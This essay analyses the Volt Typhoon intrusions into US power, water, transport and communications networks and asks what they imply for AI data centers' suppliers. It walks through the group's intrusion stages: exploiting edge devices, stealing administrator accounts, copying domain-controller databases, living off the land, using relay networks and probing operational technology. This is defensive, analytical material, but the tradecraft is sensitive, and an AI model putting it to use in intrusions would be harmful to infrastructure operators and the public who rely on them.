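# Volt Typhoon's footholds in US infrastructure as a precedent for intrusions near AI data centers

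## What is a foothold, and how does it differ from spying or attack?

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies said the hackers had apparently kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, they judged with high confidence that the group, which Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt those services in a war or major crisis. China denies any involvement.

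AI data centers, which house the chips companies use to train and run large AI models, buy their electricity, water and network connections from organisations of the same kind. If an engineer at one of those suppliers found a similar intruder, what would that mean, and what could a government reasonably do about it?

### Footholds and the networks they sit in

A foothold is hidden, lasting access to someone else's network that the intruder has not yet used to cause harm. It may be no more than a working password for an administrator's account and a way to log in from outside. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping footholds in advance so that the intruder can disrupt a target later, at a chosen time. Calling access a foothold does not imply that purpose, since a spy can hold one for years and never plan to break anything.

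A state may break into a network years before it wants any effect there, because an operation that does significant damage to a particular target usually requires access beforehand, a period of reconnaissance, and sometimes tests on a replica. The resulting capability is hard to use against a different target. A government that wants to be able to strike a given network in a crisis therefore has to begin in peacetime, even if it only wants the means in reserve and may never use them. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the security scholar Ben Buchanan contrasts network operations with older weapons, which a country could build at home and send abroad when it needed them. He quotes Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency, on states that intrude to "generate options and capabilities for themselves".

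Most organisations that run heavy equipment have two kinds of computer system. The IT network is made up of the office computers, accounts and servers used for email, invoices and files. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps, valves and cooling. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts building automation and door-access systems as OT, so the term covers the cooling plant of an office block or data center as well as the controls of a power station.

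An intruder on the IT network can read, alter or erase an organisation's records, while one who controls the OT can stop the water supply. Many organisations connect the two so that engineers can see readings at their desks and reach distant equipment without driving to it, but an intruder can use the same connection. Volt Typhoon's known footholds were mainly on IT networks, and the agencies worried about how easily the group could move from there to the OT.

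### From an office account towards a pump

CISA traced one such path at an American water and wastewater organisation. The intruders had obtained an administrator's user name and password. They used these to log in through the virtual private network, the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely, and then opened a remote-desktop session, which lets a person operate one machine from another.

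Over nine months the intruders moved from server to server. They copied documents from a file server and took more account credentials from the domain controller, the machine that checks everyone's log-ins. With enough of these credentials, an intruder can log in as almost any employee. They later reached a server next to the operational technology (OT), where an administration program kept a list of saved connections that engineers use to reach remote equipment quickly. CISA concluded that the intruders potentially had access to entries for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

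CISA does not report that the group touched a pump or a breaker at this organisation, though they did reach a control system at another victim. They used accounts and services that the organisation maintained for its own staff all the way from the log-in to the list of connections, so nothing would necessarily have looked broken.

### How an intruder stays out of sight

Specialists call this way of working "living off the land", meaning that the intruder uses the network's own administrative tools and valid accounts instead of malware. CISA (2024) and its partners published a separate guide to the technique on the same day as the Volt Typhoon finding. Security software that looks for known malicious programs detects little, because the tools came with the machines and administrators run them every day. To notice the intruder, a defender has to know what ordinary administrative work looks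 like on that network, and many organisations have never recorded it. Russian state groups also live off the land, so the technique alone is weak evidence of who the intruder is and no evidence of whether the intruder came to steal information or cause damage.

A relay network hides where an intruder is connecting from by passing the traffic through a chain of hijacked routers and other devices. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, describes the usual design. The intruder connects to an entry point, and the traffic passes through several hijacked devices before leaving from one that is usually in the same region as the target. A log-in from another continent can then look to the victim like an employee on a home connection.

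Most of the devices in these relay networks are home and small-office routers, though some are cameras and video recorders, and their owners seldom have reason to suspect anything. Volt Typhoon's network consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates. Other networks have been much larger, such as Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024.

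Like living off the land, using a relay network reveals little about an intruder's purpose. NCSC reports that Volt Typhoon used one to pre-position in critical infrastructure and that another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, used a different one for espionage. Several groups may also share a single network, and some networks carry ordinary customers' browsing too, so a defender who recognises the relay may still not know which group came through it.

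### Spying, preparing and attacking

A spying operation and an attack can be identical until the intruder acts on the target, because both first need a weakness and a way to reach it. The US National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares this to burgling a filing cabinet. The burglar needs a weakness, such as a lock that is easy to pick, and access to the cabinet, which is simple if it stands in an office in Washington and very hard if it is on the International Space Station. Only then can the burglar do something with the papers. In a network operation, specialists call this last step the "payload". A spy's payload copies information, while an attacker's alters, blocks or destroys it, or interferes with whatever the computer controls.

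The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) also distinguishes spying from attack by outcome. Spying takes out information that outsiders should not have, while an attack denies service, or damages or destroys information or the systems that hold it. The Council adds that a single operation can include a phase of each.

Preparation for an attack falls between spying and attack, but in practice it looks like spying because the intruder studies the network and equipment and maintains access. Military planners call this work "operational preparation of the environment". *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on the risk of escalation between the United States and China, describes it as groundwork for later attacks that is difficult to distinguish from espionage. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a model from the security training institute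 SANS, similarly divides an attack on control equipment into two stages, the first of which would traditionally be classed as an intelligence operation.

| | Access needed | What the intruder does with it | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | A way into the network, often through a valid account | Copies information and takes it away | Usually nothing; at most, signs of an unfamiliar log-in or of copying |
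| Preparing an attack | The same way in, and in time a route to the equipment | Studies the systems, keeps the access working, causes no harm yet | Usually nothing; if someone finds the intruder, much the same signs as spying |
| Attack | The same way in, and a route to whatever the attacker means to disrupt | Alters, blocks or destroys data, or misuses equipment | Often an outage or damage, though not always its cause |

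The need for secrecy explains much of the last column. A spy has to stay hidden because an owner who discovers the theft can change the passwords or cancel the plans. Someone preparing an attack also has to stay hidden, because the owner can close a foothold as soon as it is discovered. An attacker often has less need to hide once the damage begins.

Victims do not always recognise an attack. Stuxnet, the best-known destructive operation, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing how they ran, without the operators' knowledge. An attacker who corrupts data a little at a time may also escape notice until the errors accumulate.

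In 2014, the National Research Council wrote that almost all actual cyber incidents had been thefts of information, so a defender who found an intruder then and assumed spying would nearly always have been right. Against that record, US agencies' 2024 judgement that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption was notable. Access alone could not have shown this, so the agencies based their judgement on the group's choice of targets and its pattern of behaviour.

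An intruder's intentions can also change while the access stays the same. Buchanan points out that the operations that erased computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company needed no more access than an intrusion made for purely defensive reasons. A foothold opened for spying would be enough for that sort of crude damage if someone later gave the order.

Damaging physical equipment in a precise way requires detailed knowledge of it. According to the National Academies, small details of a system's configuration can change the outcome of an attack, and planners often cannot predict how the effects will spread. An intruder who wants a certain pump to fail on a certain day has to learn about that pump. Studying the layout of the equipment is therefore better evidence that an intruder is preparing an attack than the break-in itself, though an intelligence service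 might study the same layout only to learn how a rival's water system works.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

This uncertainty about purpose becomes dangerous between states that distrust each other. In what Buchanan (2017) calls the "cybersecurity dilemma", one state intrudes for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks a rival is planning, but the intrusion looks threatening to the state that finds it and so provokes that state. The idea extends the "security dilemma" of international relations, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe.

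### What an AI data center depends on

Like other large data centers, an AI data center consists of halls of computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. It differs in its specialised chips, which companies install in very large numbers because the chips have to work together. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, can use thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

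An AI data center's chips turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat, so the cooling has to work whenever they do. The electricity commonly comes from a utility over the grid, although some operators also generate their own. Many cooling systems use water, often from a public supply, while others recirculate their liquid and need little more. Fibre-optic cables, which telecommunications companies often own, link the site to its users and to the company's other sites.

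The data center operator can choose its own locks, passwords and staff, but it does not control the passwords at the electricity company's substation or the water utility's wells. Its own cooling and power controls are also OT, and outside contractors may maintain them. An intruder could therefore have a foothold in the data center or in a supplier's network that the operator's security team has no right to inspect.

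The evidence about Volt Typhoon applies to AI data centers only by analogy. CISA found the group mainly in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors, and did not list AI data centers among them. Two of its observations still apply fairly directly. CISA warned that access to operational technology could let an intruder manipulate the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of server rooms, which is a hazard for any building full of computers. It also found that some victims were small organisations that had limited means to defend their networks but supplied critical services to larger organisations or important locations.

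## What did Volt Typhoon do inside US utilities?

US investigators came across Volt Typhoon around August 2021, nearly two years before the public heard of it, while looking into a break-in at the Port of Houston. The intruders had exploited a flaw in a remote-access product. Morgan Adamski of the National Security Agency recalled, in The Record's *Any number given of Volt Typhoon victims ‘likely an underestimate,’ CISA says*, that the case immediately struck investigators as a different kind of state hacking. They spent the next two years gathering evidence of how the group worked.

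Federal agents also investigated on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific with a large military base. In 2022 they began visiting Melvyn Kwek, who ran cybersecurity at the Guam Power Authority, the island's only power utility. Bloomberg Law's *The US’s Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam* (2025) reports that they asked him to look at his network and then asked whether they could look at it themselves. That kind of search can take months of sifting network traffic for tiny irregularities. The US Navy is the authority's biggest customer and used 20% of the power the authority generated in 2023. TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, describes Volt Typhoon as the top suspect there, based on clues such as odd log-in patterns. US agencies have since confirmed that the group broke into organisations on Guam, but have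 not named those organisations.

### The disclosures of 2023 and 2024

Microsoft (2023) disclosed the group on 24 May 2023. It said Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted critical infrastructure organisations on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The victims were in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, maritime, government, information technology and education. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, though it also wrote that the group's behaviour suggested it intended to spy. Microsoft said it went public partly because it could not see all of the group's activity and wanted others to look for it.

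The Record's *Chinese state-backed hacking group compromised US critical infrastructure orgs* cites a New York Times report that the hackers broke into telecommunications networks in Guam and installed a malicious script. The day after Microsoft's announcement, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro told CNBC that the hackers had affected the Navy. Task & Purpose noted that he did not say where or how badly.

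Alongside Microsoft's post, seven agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*. They described a "recently discovered cluster of activity" and wrote mainly for defenders, listing traces the group tended to leave and warning that many of them also appear in ordinary administrative work. They did not claim that the group was preparing to disrupt anything.

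On 7 February 2024 the US agencies went much further, saying with high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption. By then their own staff had worked on break-ins at several infrastructure organisations, and they had concluded that the activity of the previous May was part of a broader campaign. The group had been inside some networks for at least five years, so those break-ins dated from early 2019 or earlier, more than two years before the starting date Microsoft had given.

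The US departments and agencies responsible for energy, the environment and transport security joined the 2024 advisory, as did Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Canada judged that the direct threat to its infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but it expected to be harmed too if the group disrupted American services, because the two countries' systems are closely connected.

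### The eight stages of an intrusion

CISA and its partners described a typical sequence based on the intrusions they had confirmed. The group adapted its methods to each victim, and the agencies report that it gained a way into operational technology (OT) at only some of them.

1. The group studied an organisation before breaking in. It learned how the network was laid out, what protected it, who ran it and how the staff normally behaved. The intruders could then choose which people to impersonate and do it convincingly. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a log-in would have looked odd.

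2. To get in, the group exploited flaws in edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access appliances that connect an organisation to the internet. Some were known flaws, which an owner can usually repair by installing an update. Others were "zero-days", flaws for which the maker has not yet issued a repair. Afterwards the intruders usually connected through the victim's own virtual private network, so their traffic blended in with that of staff working remotely.

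3. The next aim was an administrator's user name and password. The group often got these by exploiting a further flaw in the operating system or a network service, but sometimes the victim had left them on the edge device itself. At one organisation, a firewall held the account of an administrator with rights over the whole network.

4. With those rights the intruders could log in to other machines by remote desktop, as an administrator would. They headed for the domain controller, because whoever controls it can reach nearly every other account.

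5. They then looked around quietly, using tools already on the machines. One method was to search the log-in records for particular users and periods and save the results to a file. The records revealed who normally used which accounts and when, and the searches set off few alarms.

6. The group copied the account database from the domain controller. It lists every user and the groups they belong to, and holds their passwords in scrambled form. CISA advises any organisation that finds Volt Typhoon on its network to assume that the intruders have taken this database and to reset every password.

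7. The group then probably worked out the original passwords on its own computers. The victim would see no failed log-ins while this was happening. Each password recovered gave the intruders another genuine account, which they could use if the victim closed the one they had started with.

8. Finally, the group used its new accounts to explore further and often to look for a way into the OT. It tried the default passwords that equipment makers set at the factory. In some cases the stolen accounts were enough to open OT systems without any further trick.

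CISA's warning about server room cooling belongs to this last stage. The agency gave tampering with cooling and disrupting energy and water controls as examples of what the group could have done with such access. In some cases the intruders could also have watched a site through its surveillance cameras. CISA did not report that the group had changed the temperature anywhere.

In the deepest intrusion the agencies describe, the group moved into a control system at one organisation and was in a position to move into a second one. CISA did not say which sector the organisation was in or what either system controlled.

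### Years of small visits

Once the group had working accounts, it did very little with them. According to Adamski, in The Record, the intruders might take a minor action only every month or two, and many victims' log-in records did not go back far enough to show a pattern. The group also deleted selected records to hide its activity.

Stolen logins stop working when employees leave or organisations change passwords, so the group kept returning for new ones. At one victim it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it copied the database twice in nine months. The repeated thefts are some of the best evidence that the group wanted to keep its access, since an intruder who only wanted documents would have had little reason to return for new passwords.

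At another organisation, the intruders logged in to a network administrator's computer and apparently took the web browser's history. About four months later they came back for the passwords saved in the browser and the key needed to decrypt them. CISA thinks the group used such data to find administrators' personal email addresses and learn of planned network changes that might shut it out.

Security companies had reported that the group collected passwords, looked around and did not take data. CISA said this was consistent with its own observations, but it also found cases where the group took documents. At one organisation the intruders collected diagrams and manuals for OT, including control systems, the relays that protect power lines from faults, and switchgear. At another they went through folders that held construction drawings. Both accounts can be true if the companies meant data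 in bulk, and Adamski said that investigators did not see large amounts leaving victims' networks. A few engineering diagrams take up little space, so a defender who watches for big transfers could easily miss them.

Cynthia Kaiser, of the FBI's cyber division, said the intruders were good at finding links between networks that victims believed were separate. In some cases the link was a single administrator who had access to both. She also described awkward visits to organisations that did not know who had access to their security products or when anyone had last checked them.

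### Littleton, Massachusetts

The best-documented victim is a small utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments. It supplies power to Littleton and Boxborough, about 30 miles north-west of Boston, and water to Littleton. The utility generates no electricity of its own and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions.

On the Friday before Thanksgiving in November 2023, the general manager, Nick Lawler, got a call from a man who said he was from the FBI and that Volt Typhoon had broken into the utility. The caller asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam and called the FBI's local office to check, but he wasn't convinced until agents from the FBI and CISA arrived the following Monday, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities.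 The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, took the call, but its account is otherwise similar.

The utility happened to be installing sensors on its OT network under a programme run by the association and the Department of Energy. The sensors had been running for a month or two and helped the staff see where the intruders had gone and when. The supplier was Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment and tracks the group as Voltzite. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* reports that its analysts found the intruders moving between machines close to the OT, using file sharing and remote desktop.

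Dragos wrote the case study to promote its monitoring service and left out the FBI's call. Few utilities of Littleton's size can afford the equipment it had, but by Lawler's account the sensors confirmed the break-in only after the FBI had warned him.

SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders were inside for more than 300 days, starting in February 2023 according to Dragos. But the FBI's call came slightly less than 300 days after February 1, so the total seems to include part of the month after the call, when federal investigators left the intruders in place, with Lawler's permission, to study them. This kept the utility exposed for about another month.

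During those months the group took operating procedures for the OT and data on the physical layout of the local grid. Dragos found no sensitive customer information among the stolen material. It told SecurityWeek that the group could use the documents to see exactly where to strike if it ever moved to the second stage of the SANS model, attacking the equipment itself. Dragos had seen the group take similar maps of energy systems from many other victims.

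Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, gave a slightly different account in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. He said the intruders gained access and then tried to lie dormant, without spending more time collecting intelligence. Dragos's account is the better guide to what happened at Littleton, because Dragos examined the utility's network and named the kinds of documents that were taken. The intruders evidently did collect intelligence there, though it was narrow and concerned the equipment.

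CBS also reported that intruders in control of the town's water system could have poisoned the water. Investigators found the intruders before they had any operational control. The damage they could have done with that control would have depended on the treatment plant's safeguards, which the public accounts do not describe.

Lawler has described several weaknesses that made the break-in easier. A contractor had not installed a firewall update, the utility did not regularly change the passwords on important systems, and the network was "flat", meaning that anyone with an administrator's account could reach all of it. He also told Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* that the firewall had a zero-day flaw, which would mean no update existed when the intruders first used it. Both statements can be true if the maker issued the update later and the contractor failed to install it. The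 timing matters for other utilities because prompt updates would have kept the intruders out only if the update was available before they broke in.

With CISA's help, the utility rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated its important parts from one another. A year later, Lawler said the break-in had not harmed the utility or its customers.

### How many victims?

US officials have never published a total number of victims. The most widely cited figure, 200, comes from what Lawler says federal agents told him in November 2023. The American Public Power Association wrote of about 200 critical infrastructure entities, while Lawler spoke on Boston 25 News of 200 utilities. The difference is large, because a count of utilities alone would leave out ports, telephone companies and transport operators. Either count can include only the victims the government knew of at the time.

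Officials have declined to say how many victims Volt Typhoon has. In March 2024, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency would not tell reporters precisely how many remained, according to Government Executive (2024). Two months later Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, said any figure was "likely an underestimate" because the group was targeting a broad range of small and medium-sized companies, not the largest and most important operators. Defense One's *China's Volt Typhoon campaign is metastasizing* (2024) reported that Adamski said the number was too hard to measure while investigators were still chasing the group, and that CISA's Andrew Scott said only China knew it. Kaiser added that even organisations that had searched and found nothing might still be compromised.

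These officials had an interest in persuading companies to look for intruders, and a large, unknown number of victims makes that easier. They still had a good reason not to give a total, because a group that uses genuine accounts and deletes records will leave some victims with nothing to find, and a small company may never look.

The agencies have been more definite about sectors, and most of the break-ins they confirmed were at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Fortune (2024) reported that Dragos found the group in the emergency services network of a large American city in January 2024, where it had apparently gone to steal geographical data and had not reached the OT. Dragos had also seen the group target companies that transmit and distribute electricity in Africa. CBS News lists New York's transport authority and 13 gas pipeline operators among the places that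 China is believed to have targeted over the years, but it does not attribute that targeting to Volt Typhoon, so they do not belong in a count of the group's victims.

In October 2026 the telecommunications company Lumen said that it had followed Volt Typhoon through a newer relay network for about three years and had notified hundreds of victims, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which summarises several outlets' reports. Some victims were in the water, energy, transport and aviation sectors, but most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, so the total is a poor guide to how many utilities the group entered. Lumen's lead researcher cautioned that the findings were not "a complete census". The total also can't be added to the FBI's 200, because the two counts may include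 some of the same organisations.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the group's activity had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. According to The Vanguard USA's account of his article, the group had targeted the department's facilities over the past year, and several utilities had dealt with problems related to the group. Neither claim establishes that the intruders got in or reached any equipment.

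*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a summary for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, describes the Volt Typhoon campaign as ongoing since mid-2021. It classifies the campaign as data theft and "hijacking with misuse", and does not list disruption among the incident types.

Most of the victims' names remain secret. CBS said Littleton was the only utility that would talk to it about being hacked by China, and Dragos said it could not share much of what it knew about Littleton because law enforcement work was continuing. The government has not said how many organisations had intruders within reach of their OT. It has not named the one organisation where the group entered a control system, so outside engineers cannot check how close that intrusion came to stopping a service.

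## Why did officials read it as preparation for disruption?

US agencies based their February 2024 judgement on which organisations Volt Typhoon chose to enter and how it behaved inside them. CISA wrote that neither was "consistent with traditional cyber espionage or intelligence gathering operations". Less than nine months earlier, Microsoft had described the same group as one that "typically focuses on espionage and information gathering". Investigators still had not caught the group damaging anything by 2024, so they inferred its purpose from what it did and left alone.

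The agencies made this judgement with "high confidence". In American intelligence reports, that phrase describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and the judgement can still be wrong. The agencies may also have had secret evidence, such as intercepted messages. Outsiders can test only the agencies' published reasoning.

### The indicators, one at a time

Many of the victims had little that a spy would normally want. For example, a foreign government would learn almost nothing about American weapons, diplomacy or technology from the utility in Littleton. But an attacker who wanted to cut off services would have an obvious reason to break into a small supplier, especially one that serves an important place.

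Spying would explain the group's presence in small utilities only if it entered them by accident or on the way to somewhere else. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that the group's choice of telecommunications and electricity companies was "not a spray and pray", according to Fortune. Lee's company sells protection to such firms, and the group could have collected whatever networks happened to be open, because it broke in through flaws in widely used firewalls. But the group's behaviour supports him, since an intruder who had entered a network by accident would have had little reason to keep returning to it for years.

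Most of the targets in Lumen's 2026 findings, however, were government bodies, defence contractors and universities, which are common targets for espionage. Volt Typhoon therefore probably spies as well, so identifying the group is not enough to establish why it entered a particular network.

The group also took little data, so espionage would have been a weak reason to risk discovery. CISA concluded from the group's long periods of inactivity that it wanted to keep its access but had no immediate use for it.

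Those who prefer the spying explanation can argue that investigators missed thefts because the group deleted records, or that the group wanted only a few documents, which was true at some victims. The kind of document is then better evidence of the group's purpose than the amount. CISA judged that the group "primarily collects information that would facilitate follow-on actions with physical impacts", citing equipment diagrams and manuals that the group had collected at one victim.

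The repeated theft of passwords is weaker evidence of planned disruption than it first appears. A security company saw the group copying credentials from one victim at regular intervals, but spies need working passwords too. Long-term access is also common in espionage. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* reports that the National Security Agency and its partners have warned of Chinese-backed campaigns to gain such access to government, telecommunications and military networks.

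Volt Typhoon kept its access for years but, oddly, collected little with it. This fits spying only if the group was saving the access for later, perhaps to watch how a town or a military base coped during a war. An intelligence service might well want that, and the log-in records could not rule it out.

The group's interest in operational technology (OT) is harder to explain as spying. At the water organisation where the intruders reached a server next to the OT, CISA thought they had probably chosen that server to pre-position. At other victims they tried the factory passwords on OT equipment, and at one they entered a control system. The layout of one small town's grid has little commercial value, though a spy might want the engineering knowledge. Still, a military planner might want to know how fragile American networks are without intending to attack them.

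Someone could collect that knowledge from documents alone. Testing passwords on working equipment risks discovery, and its main benefit is the ability to operate the equipment. Spying would explain the testing only with a further assumption, such as that the group wanted live readings of how much power a base was drawing. Public accounts do not describe the group collecting such readings.

Location is the most ambiguous indicator. American forces would depend on Guam in a war over Taiwan. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Congress that an attack on infrastructure there could have "a very significant impact" on the regional American commander's options. He mentioned communications and the use of the military's most lethal weapons. The break-in at the Port of Houston also fits a plan to interfere with transport.

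Guam is also one of the first places in the Pacific where a Chinese spy would want access, since anyone inside its telephone companies might learn about the movements of ships and aircraft. Espionage explains intrusions into those companies more easily than intrusions into a power or water utility. Two other cases do not fit a pattern of targeting American military supply. Littleton is on the opposite side of the country from the Pacific, and Dragos saw the group target electricity companies in Africa. The African cases could be espionage, or the group could have a broader interest in how power networks work.

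### How much the indicators add up to

Evidence supports pre-positioning over spying only if an intruder preparing an attack would be more likely to leave it than a spy would. It also matters how common each kind of intrusion is, and nearly all those known in 2014 were thefts of information, according to the National Research Council.

Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose there are 50 spying intrusions for every one that prepares an attack, and each of the five indicators is twice as likely to appear in preparation as in spying, independently of the others. Together the indicators multiply the odds of preparation by 32 (2⁵), so spying remains more likely. If each indicator is instead four times as likely to appear in preparation, they multiply the odds by 1,024, and preparation becomes more likely by about 20 to 1.

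The indicators are not independent, though. An intruder who wants to keep access for a long time will stay quiet, take little and renew stolen passwords, so those three clues should count as closer to one. The case for planned disruption therefore rests mostly on the group's interest in operational technology (OT) and its decision to spend years inside small utilities. Both are well established at the victims CISA describes in detail. They are much weaker evidence of planned disruption at a university or defence contractor that found the same group on its network but no sign of interest in equipment.

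### Salt Typhoon

Comparing Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, makes the difference clearer. Microsoft gives every group that it traces to China the family name "Typhoon", so the shared name implies no link beyond the country. Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) reports that hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security used this access to spy on the unencrypted calls and texts of scores of senior officials and political figures, including some who worked on the presidential campaigns of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

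The Salt Typhoon intruders had an obvious use for what they took. They broke into phone companies and collected the conversations of people whom any foreign government would want to overhear. Officials called these intrusions a historic counterintelligence failure, but thought them similar to the spying that the United States does against its adversaries. They regarded Volt Typhoon's break-ins, by contrast, as an unacceptable provocation.

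Volt Typhoon also entered communications companies, so the industry alone does not distinguish it from Salt Typhoon. If investigators had found Salt Typhoon before it collected any calls, they might have seen only a quiet intruder using administrators' passwords in a telephone company. Access to a telephone network could also let an intruder disrupt it, so calling Salt Typhoon espionage describes only what the group has done so far.

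### Wray's testimony

Christopher Wray, then the director of the FBI, gave Congress the government's interpretation on 31 January 2024, a week before the agencies published theirs. He said that China's hackers were positioning themselves on American infrastructure "in preparation to wreak havoc and cause real-world harm" to Americans, if and when China decided to strike (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security*, 2024). He based this partly on the hackers' targets, which included civilian infrastructure as well as political and military targets, and concluded that "low blows against civilians are part of China's plan".

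Wray's wording was stronger than the advisory's. CISA and its partners wrote that they were concerned about what the group could do with its access in a crisis, while Wray spoke of a plan. He testified with Nakasone and Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, and the three of them led the American agencies that wrote the advisory, so their testimony is not independent support for it. The hearing is useful mainly as a record of how the officials understood the threat.

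Some members of the committee went further than the evidence. Mike Gallagher, the chairman, compared the intrusions to placing bombs on bridges, water plants and power stations. He and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, spoke of malware inside American utilities, and Krishnamoorthi said that China would only have to activate it. But Volt Typhoon mostly kept passwords and ways to get back in, not malware, so an operator would have to return, find a route to the equipment and interfere with it, rather than just send a signal.

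Gallagher also said there was "no pure intelligence-gathering rationale" for the break-ins. CISA was less definite, saying that the pattern was inconsistent with traditional espionage.

### What Americans say about Chinese doctrine

Officials also pointed to Chinese military thinking. Easterly told the committee that Chinese doctrine is to try to induce panic in an adversary's society. Krishnamoorthi said that strategists in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, openly discuss coordinating missile strikes with cyberattacks and aim to "shake the enemy's will to war". He did not name the text he was quoting, so the transcript does not show who wrote it, when, or whether it was an order, a textbook or one officer's essay.

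If the descriptions are accurate, they make the agencies' reading more believable, because an army that writes about striking infrastructure at the start of a war has a reason to want access beforehand. But military writers in many countries discuss attacks on an enemy's power and transport, and most of what they discuss never becomes an operation. Doctrine can give some reason to expect pre-positioning in general, but it cannot show that the people who copied the passwords at Littleton were acting on it.

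### The Geneva meeting

The only reported Chinese comment that supports the American reading came at a half-day meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024, ten months after the advisory. The Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting in April 2025, citing unnamed current and former US officials. About a dozen people attended, including senior officials from the State Department, the National Security Council, the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies. Nate Fick, then the American ambassador for cyberspace, led the meeting. The only Chinese participant the newspaper named was Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the foreign ministry.

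According to a former US official, the Americans told the Chinese delegation that China did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or the extent to which the United States would regard it as an act of war. Wang then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said China was responsible. The former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

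Later accounts were less cautious. Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity targeting US* (2025) opened by saying that China had admitted responsibility for the first time, though it mentioned the ambiguity further down. Taiwan News quoted the former official as saying that "the American delegation" took the remarks as an admission, without the word "most". The security writer Bruce Schneier better reflected the ambiguity in his headline, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

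China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the story "complete disinformation that distorts reality" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). The story came from unnamed officials' recollections of a private conversation, and no transcript is public. The officials had gone to Geneva already believing China was responsible, which would have made them more likely to interpret what was said there as a confession.

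Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge the intrusions, even in private, only on instructions from the top of the government. But one of the American delegation's aims in Geneva was to convey doubts that China's political and military leaders, including President Xi Jinping, were fully aware of what the hackers were doing. If those doubts were justified, Wang may have been defending an operation that he and his superiors knew little about.

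Even so, it is informative that Wang reportedly talked about Taiwan. A diplomat who wanted to calm the Americans could have hinted that the group was only gathering intelligence, as both countries do. Wang may have been describing the real purpose of the footholds, or he may have been repeating the Americans' own accusation to frighten them further. Both would make the footholds part of a threat, but only the first would show what the intruders intended when they broke in.

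### China's denial

China has publicly argued that the group is not Chinese. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports making this case in 2024. The first, *Volt Typhoon* (April 2024), contains the most evidence. It begins with the fair complaint that Microsoft and the Western agencies had called the group a Chinese state actor without publishing the details that led them to China.

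CVERC then tried to identify the group itself, in four steps.

1. It collected the digital fingerprints of 29 files that Microsoft and the agencies had linked to Volt Typhoon.
2. It looked them up on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files, and found 13.
3. It noted the internet addresses that VirusTotal associated with those 13 files, and picked out five.
4. It found the same five addresses in a report by the security company ThreatMon on Dark Power, a criminal group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom.

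CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely to be a criminal gang.

The link is weak because many unrelated programs can contact the same internet address when a hosting company or update service has many customers. Two of the five addresses were associated with all 13 files, as we would expect of either a common service or a shared criminal server, and CVERC did not rule out the common service. The method also depends on malicious files, which this group seldom used. An investigator who found only stolen passwords and built-in tools would have nothing to send to VirusTotal.

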